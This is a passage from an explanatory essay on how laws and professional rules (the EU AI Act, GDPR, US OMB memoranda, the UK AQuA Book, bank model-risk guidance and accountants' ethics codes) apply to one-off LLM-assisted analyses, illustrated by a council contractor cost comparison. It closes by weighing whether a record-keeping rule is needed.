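Ledger:         A £210,000, B £240,000 (both match)
Limits:         B is cheaper if A's costs rise by 3%.
                No data on quality.
File:           cleaning_v3.xlsx, read-only, hash attached
LLM:            Name, version and full conversation attached
Asked by:       Facilities manager
Calculated by:  Procurement officer, using the LLM
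Checked by:     Finance officer
Approved by:    Director
Valid for:      This file only
```

If a late invoice adds £6,000 to site 1 the next morning, the file changes, so the signature no longer applies. Both contractors then cost £24.00 an hour, and the director has to decide again.

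## What laws and professional rules require

The record that the council's director signed contains more than most laws would require for the same decision. Rules about AI mostly cover particular systems and uses, so they usually don't apply to an official who pastes a spreadsheet into a general-purpose assistant. Older rules on public money, personal data and professional conduct often do apply, although few were written with AI in mind.

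### The EU's AI Act

The AI Act puts most of its duties on providers and deployers. The amended text in Osborne Clarke's *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) defines providers as those that develop an AI system or sell it under their own name, and deployers as those that use one under their authority for anything other than private purposes. When an official opens Copilot at work, Microsoft is the provider and the council is the deployer, so the deployer's duties fall on the council rather than the official. The Act doesn't cover a British council unless somebody uses the output in the EU, so this example assumes the same cleaning contract is in Dublin.

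The EU AI Act's strictest duties apply only to "high-risk" systems. *Article 14*, in the European Commission's text, requires providers to design these systems so that people can oversee them effectively. These people must be able to understand the system's limits, interpret its output, override it and stop it. They must also be able to stay aware of automation bias, which the article names.

*Article 26*, as published by the European Commission, sets separate duties for deployers. They must assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support. They must also follow the provider's instructions, suspend and report the system if they have reason to think it presents a serious risk, and tell people when it helps to make decisions about them. A public authority can't use a high-risk system that is missing from the EU's database. These duties resemble the conditions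 that Sterz and colleagues set for effective oversight, but neither article requires anyone to measure how many errors the overseer catches.

The Dublin comparison wouldn't be high-risk, because procurement isn't one of the areas in the Act's list of high-risk uses. The European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026) explain that the list is exhaustive and covers specific uses in eight areas, including employment, law enforcement and essential services. It includes deciding who qualifies for essential public benefits and judging a person's creditworthiness, but not judging a company's. A bank could therefore ask an LLM whether contractor A can afford its loan, and even assess the owner backing the loan, without the use becoming high-risk.

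The answer changes if the Dublin official pastes in a list of people claiming an essential benefit and asks who qualifies. This use would stay on the list even if a colleague approved each answer, because the classification depends on the system's purpose rather than how closely people supervise it. The European Commission says that a system that only suggests which office should handle a claim is not on the list.

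Responsibility for the benefits analysis is harder to assign, because the official used a general-purpose system. Under the European Commission's draft, such a system counts as high-risk if its maker presents it as broadly useful and doesn't consistently exclude high-risk uses. An exclusion in the terms of service isn't enough if the advertising promotes those uses. If the maker has properly excluded them and a customer uses the system for one anyway, the customer may have changed its intended purpose and so taken on the provider's duties. These are much heavier than a customer's usual duties and include technical documentation and a formal assessment before use.

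It is unclear whether one pasted spreadsheet could have that effect. The Commission is preparing separate guidelines on this question, and the May 2026 draft isn't binding.

None of the high-risk duties applies yet. They were due to start on 2 August 2026 for the listed uses and a year later for AI in regulated products, but the European Parliament and Council's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) moved those dates to 2 December 2027 and 2 August 2028. Systems already in use by then are exempt until their design changes significantly, but those intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030. The dates were moved partly because the technical standards weren't ready. European Parliament Research's *AI Act* (2025), updated in October 2026, lists one published standard for high-risk systems, with the rest still in development.

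One of the Act's duties already applies to the Dublin official's use of AI, because it covers every AI system that people use at work. From February 2025 the Act required employers to ensure that their staff knew enough about AI. The 2026 amendment weakened this duty, and employers now have to take measures to support their staff's "AI literacy". A council could probably comply with a training course that doesn't cover subtotals.

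### Personal data

Article 22 of the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) gives people a right not to be subject to a decision based solely on automated processing if the decision has legal or similarly significant effects on them. Exceptions apply to contracts, consent and decisions that a law authorises. The organisation that decides how to use the data is responsible for complying, and under most of these exceptions it must let the person contest the decision and ask for a human to intervene.

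Article 22 doesn't cover a comparison of two companies, or a decision that an official really makes, even with an LLM's help. But an official's signature alone may not be enough to put a decision outside the article. In 2023 the EU's Court of Justice ruled that a credit agency's score can be an automated decision if the lender "draws strongly" on it. By the same reasoning, an official who approves whatever the LLM recommends could be breaking the rule without knowing it. In 2025 Britain replaced its version of Article 22 with a looser one, which depends on whether there was "meaningful human involvement" in the decision.

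The rest of the GDPR affects the official much sooner. Pasting a sheet with people's names into an assistant already counts as processing personal data, so the council needs a legal basis before the LLM calculates anything. The regulation also requires organisations to keep personal data accurate, which could cover a wrong figure about a claimant. It does not protect contractor B if the council gets the contractor's hourly rate wrong.

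### Government analysts

In April 2025 the US Office of Management and Budget, which oversees how federal agencies run, issued a memorandum on agencies' use of AI, M-25-21. It sets minimum practices for "high-impact" AI, including testing, an impact assessment, human oversight and a way for people to appeal. AI is high-impact when its output is a "principal basis" for a decision with a significant effect on matters such as civil rights, safety or access to important services.

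The words "principal basis" leave a lot of room for interpretation. The VA could argue that an LLM's list of contracts was never the principal basis for a cancellation, because people reviewed each contract. The same argument would fail under the EU's draft guidelines, where human review doesn't change a system's classification. But M-25-21 also told every agency to write a policy on acceptable use of generative AI, the kind that produces text or code, and an American official who pastes a spreadsheet into an LLM must still do what that policy requires.

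The companion memorandum, M-25-22, covers buying AI and puts its duties on the agency's purchasing staff. It excludes common commercial products with AI embedded in them, such as a word processor. That exclusion may also apply to an assistant inside a spreadsheet program. In December 2025 the office added M-26-04, which requires LLM contracts to call for truthful answers that acknowledge uncertainty. The requirement is reasonable, but it does not rule out a truthful answer to the wrong question, such as £22.50 for the average of B's site rates.

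The UK government's AQuA Book comes closest to directly covering data analysis by LLMs. Under it, a ministry official who asks an LLM to compare two contractors needs a separate assurer. The first edition, in 2015, followed the collapse of the competition for the West Coast rail franchise, in which officials had made mistakes with a financial model. But the book is guidance written mainly for central government, so councils can choose whether to adopt it.

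### Banks

American banks used to manage the risk of wrong calculations under a 2011 letter known as SR 11-7. On 17 April 2026, the Federal Reserve, the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC) and the Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation replaced it with SR 26-2 (Federal Reserve, *Revised Guidance on Model Risk Management*, 2026). The new guidance is mainly for banks with more than $30 billion in assets.

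The Federal Reserve's *Supervisory Guidance on Model Risk Management* defines a "model" as a complex quantitative method that uses statistical, economic or financial theory to turn data into estimates. The definition excludes "simple arithmetic calculations, such as those found within spreadsheets". A footnote also excludes generative and agentic AI because they are new and changing quickly. The guidance therefore does not cover a bank analyst's use of an LLM to calculate an average cost, since both exclusions apply.

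The workbook that an LLM produces might still count as a model. A company valuation applies financial theory, and if it is complex enough, it should count whether a person or an LLM wrote the formulas. The bank would then be expected to list it in an inventory, document it and normally validate it before first use. It would also need what the regulators call "effective challenge", meaning criticism from experts who are independent and senior enough to get the model changed. The valuation of contractor A only divides one number by another, so it is probably too simple to count as a model, however large its error.

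Regulators won't criticize a bank merely for departing from SR 26-2, but they can still act against unsafe or unsound practices that result from managing models badly. The footnote leaves banks to choose suitable controls for tools the guidance doesn't cover. According to KPMG, the agencies planned to ask for information about AI models, including generative ones.

Regulators have meanwhile begun asking about AI during routine examinations, according to *Bank Regulators Probe Industry Use of AI* (PYMNTS, June 2026). The OCC (2026) has given its examiners a framework for banks' use of what it calls "Super Intelligence" in ordinary business such as credit decisions. The framework includes human-in-the-loop controls, risk tiers and documentation. *State bank examiners get a playbook for inspecting AI* (Pape, 2026) reports that the umbrella group for state regulators, whose members supervise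 about 79% of American banks, has published its own questions and risk tiers.

Britain's bank supervisor has a broader rule. Its principles, in force since May 2024, ask banks to consider similar controls for complex calculations that don't count as models but materially affect decisions. Such a rule could cover a large workbook built by an LLM, whether or not it contains financial theory.

### Accountants and auditors

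Under the accounting profession's international ethics code, an accountant who intends to use "the output of technology" has a personal duty to determine whether it is appropriate for the intended purpose. The revision that added these words took effect in December 2024. The duty applies whether the technology is a registered system or a chat window, so a qualified accountant in the council's finance office who passed on £22.50 without asking how the LLM had calculated it would struggle to defend that.

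International standards also require auditors to document their work well enough that an experienced auditor with no connection to the audit could understand what the team did, what evidence it obtained and what it concluded. If that evidence includes an LLM's calculation, a screenshot of the answer is unlikely to be enough. The same standards require auditors who rely on a company's own figures to consider whether those figures are accurate and complete, whichever software produced them.

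These rules bind members of the profession and audit firms. The procurement officer who typed the prompt may be neither.

### Analyses that nobody records

| Rule | Does it cover the cleaning comparison? | Record required | What happens on failure |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI Act, high-risk duties | No | System logs for at least six months | Fines of up to €15 million or 3% of turnover, though each country decides whether to fine public bodies |
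| AI Act, staff training | Yes, in the EU | None specified | Left to national law |
| GDPR, Article 22 | No, it protects only people | Evidence of compliance, and an impact assessment for risky uses | Fines of up to €20 million or 4% of turnover, and claims for compensation |
| M-25-21 | Probably only through an agency's own policy | Impact assessment and a list of AI uses | The agency must stop a high-impact use that doesn't comply, unless it grants a waiver |
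| AQuA Book | Yes, in central government | Evidence of the checks and a statement of limitations | No penalty of its own |
| SR 26-2 | No | Inventory and documentation, both recommended | Nothing, unless the bank's practices are unsafe or unlawful |
| Accountants' ethics code | Yes, if an accountant uses the figure | Documentation encouraged, and compulsory in an audit | Professional discipline |

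The AI-specific rules miss the council's mistake because they apply to AI systems, not to individual analyses. A provider assesses a system's purpose before selling it, and an agency lists the system once in its inventory. The £22.50 figure came from a question that somebody typed one afternoon. An inventory could list the council's use of Copilot and still contain no information about the thousands of analyses its staff have done with it.

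Guidance on formal models has the same gap for a different reason. It sorts calculations by complexity as well as importance, so it can miss a plain average even when much depends on it.

Logs don't solve this problem either. They may show the prompt and the answer but not which version of the ledger was right. Six months is also a short time to keep them, since in the council's case the wrong rate turned up in a budget a year after the analysis. If an official uses a personal account, the employer may have no log at all.

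### Whether one-off analyses need a binding rule

People who favour binding rules can point out that existing duties mostly take effect after the damage is done, and only if somebody complains. Contractor A can challenge the award only if it learns that the council averaged the site rates. The humanities grant holders did win in court, but on grounds that would have applied even if ChatGPT's labels had been accurate. People also tend to set voluntary guidance aside when a deadline is close. In finance, *AGs warn Congress that AI threatens the financial system* (Pape, 2026) reports that state attorneys general want Congress to go in the opposite direction from the federal agencies that left agentic AI out of their guidance.

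Others think the existing duties are enough. Harker (2026), in *Bank examiners already have a good template for regulating AI*, argues that examiners already have tools to ensure that banks' AI systems operate safely. American Banker's *Regulatory silence on generative AI isn't a license for inaction* similarly argues that a bank's obligations still apply when a regulator leaves a technology out of one document. Britain's Procurement Act 2023 requires a council awarding a public contract to keep records sufficient to explain its material decisions, generally for three years. This duty also applies when a decision relies on a figure from an LLM.

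The AI Act's history also counts against writing more rules specifically for AI. Lawmakers had to postpone its high-risk duties before they applied. Raposo (2026), in *A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem*, argues that the Act demands too much of high-risk systems and that the 2026 changes mainly bought time. Extending those duties to every spreadsheet question would be far worse. An office that runs 100 analyses a month, with half an hour of paperwork for each, would spend 50 hours a month on records, mostly for charts that nobody will look at again. A compulsory signature could also become a formality, which is Green's objection to compulsory human oversight.

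A narrower rule on record-keeping seems easier to defend than a duty to "oversee" the LLM, because it would let an auditor or a losing bidder redo the calculation. When a public body awards a contract, ends a grant or refuses a benefit, the law could require it to keep the question, the source file, the calculation and the name of the person who checked it. The council's record contains all of this in about a dozen lines. Such a rule wouldn't have stopped the LLM from averaging the site rates, and no study has tested whether it would reduce errors.

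The rule should apply whether or not anyone used AI. The inspector general didn't blame AI for the VA's $120.9 billion figure, but Congress needed the calculation behind it just as much as if AI had been at fault.
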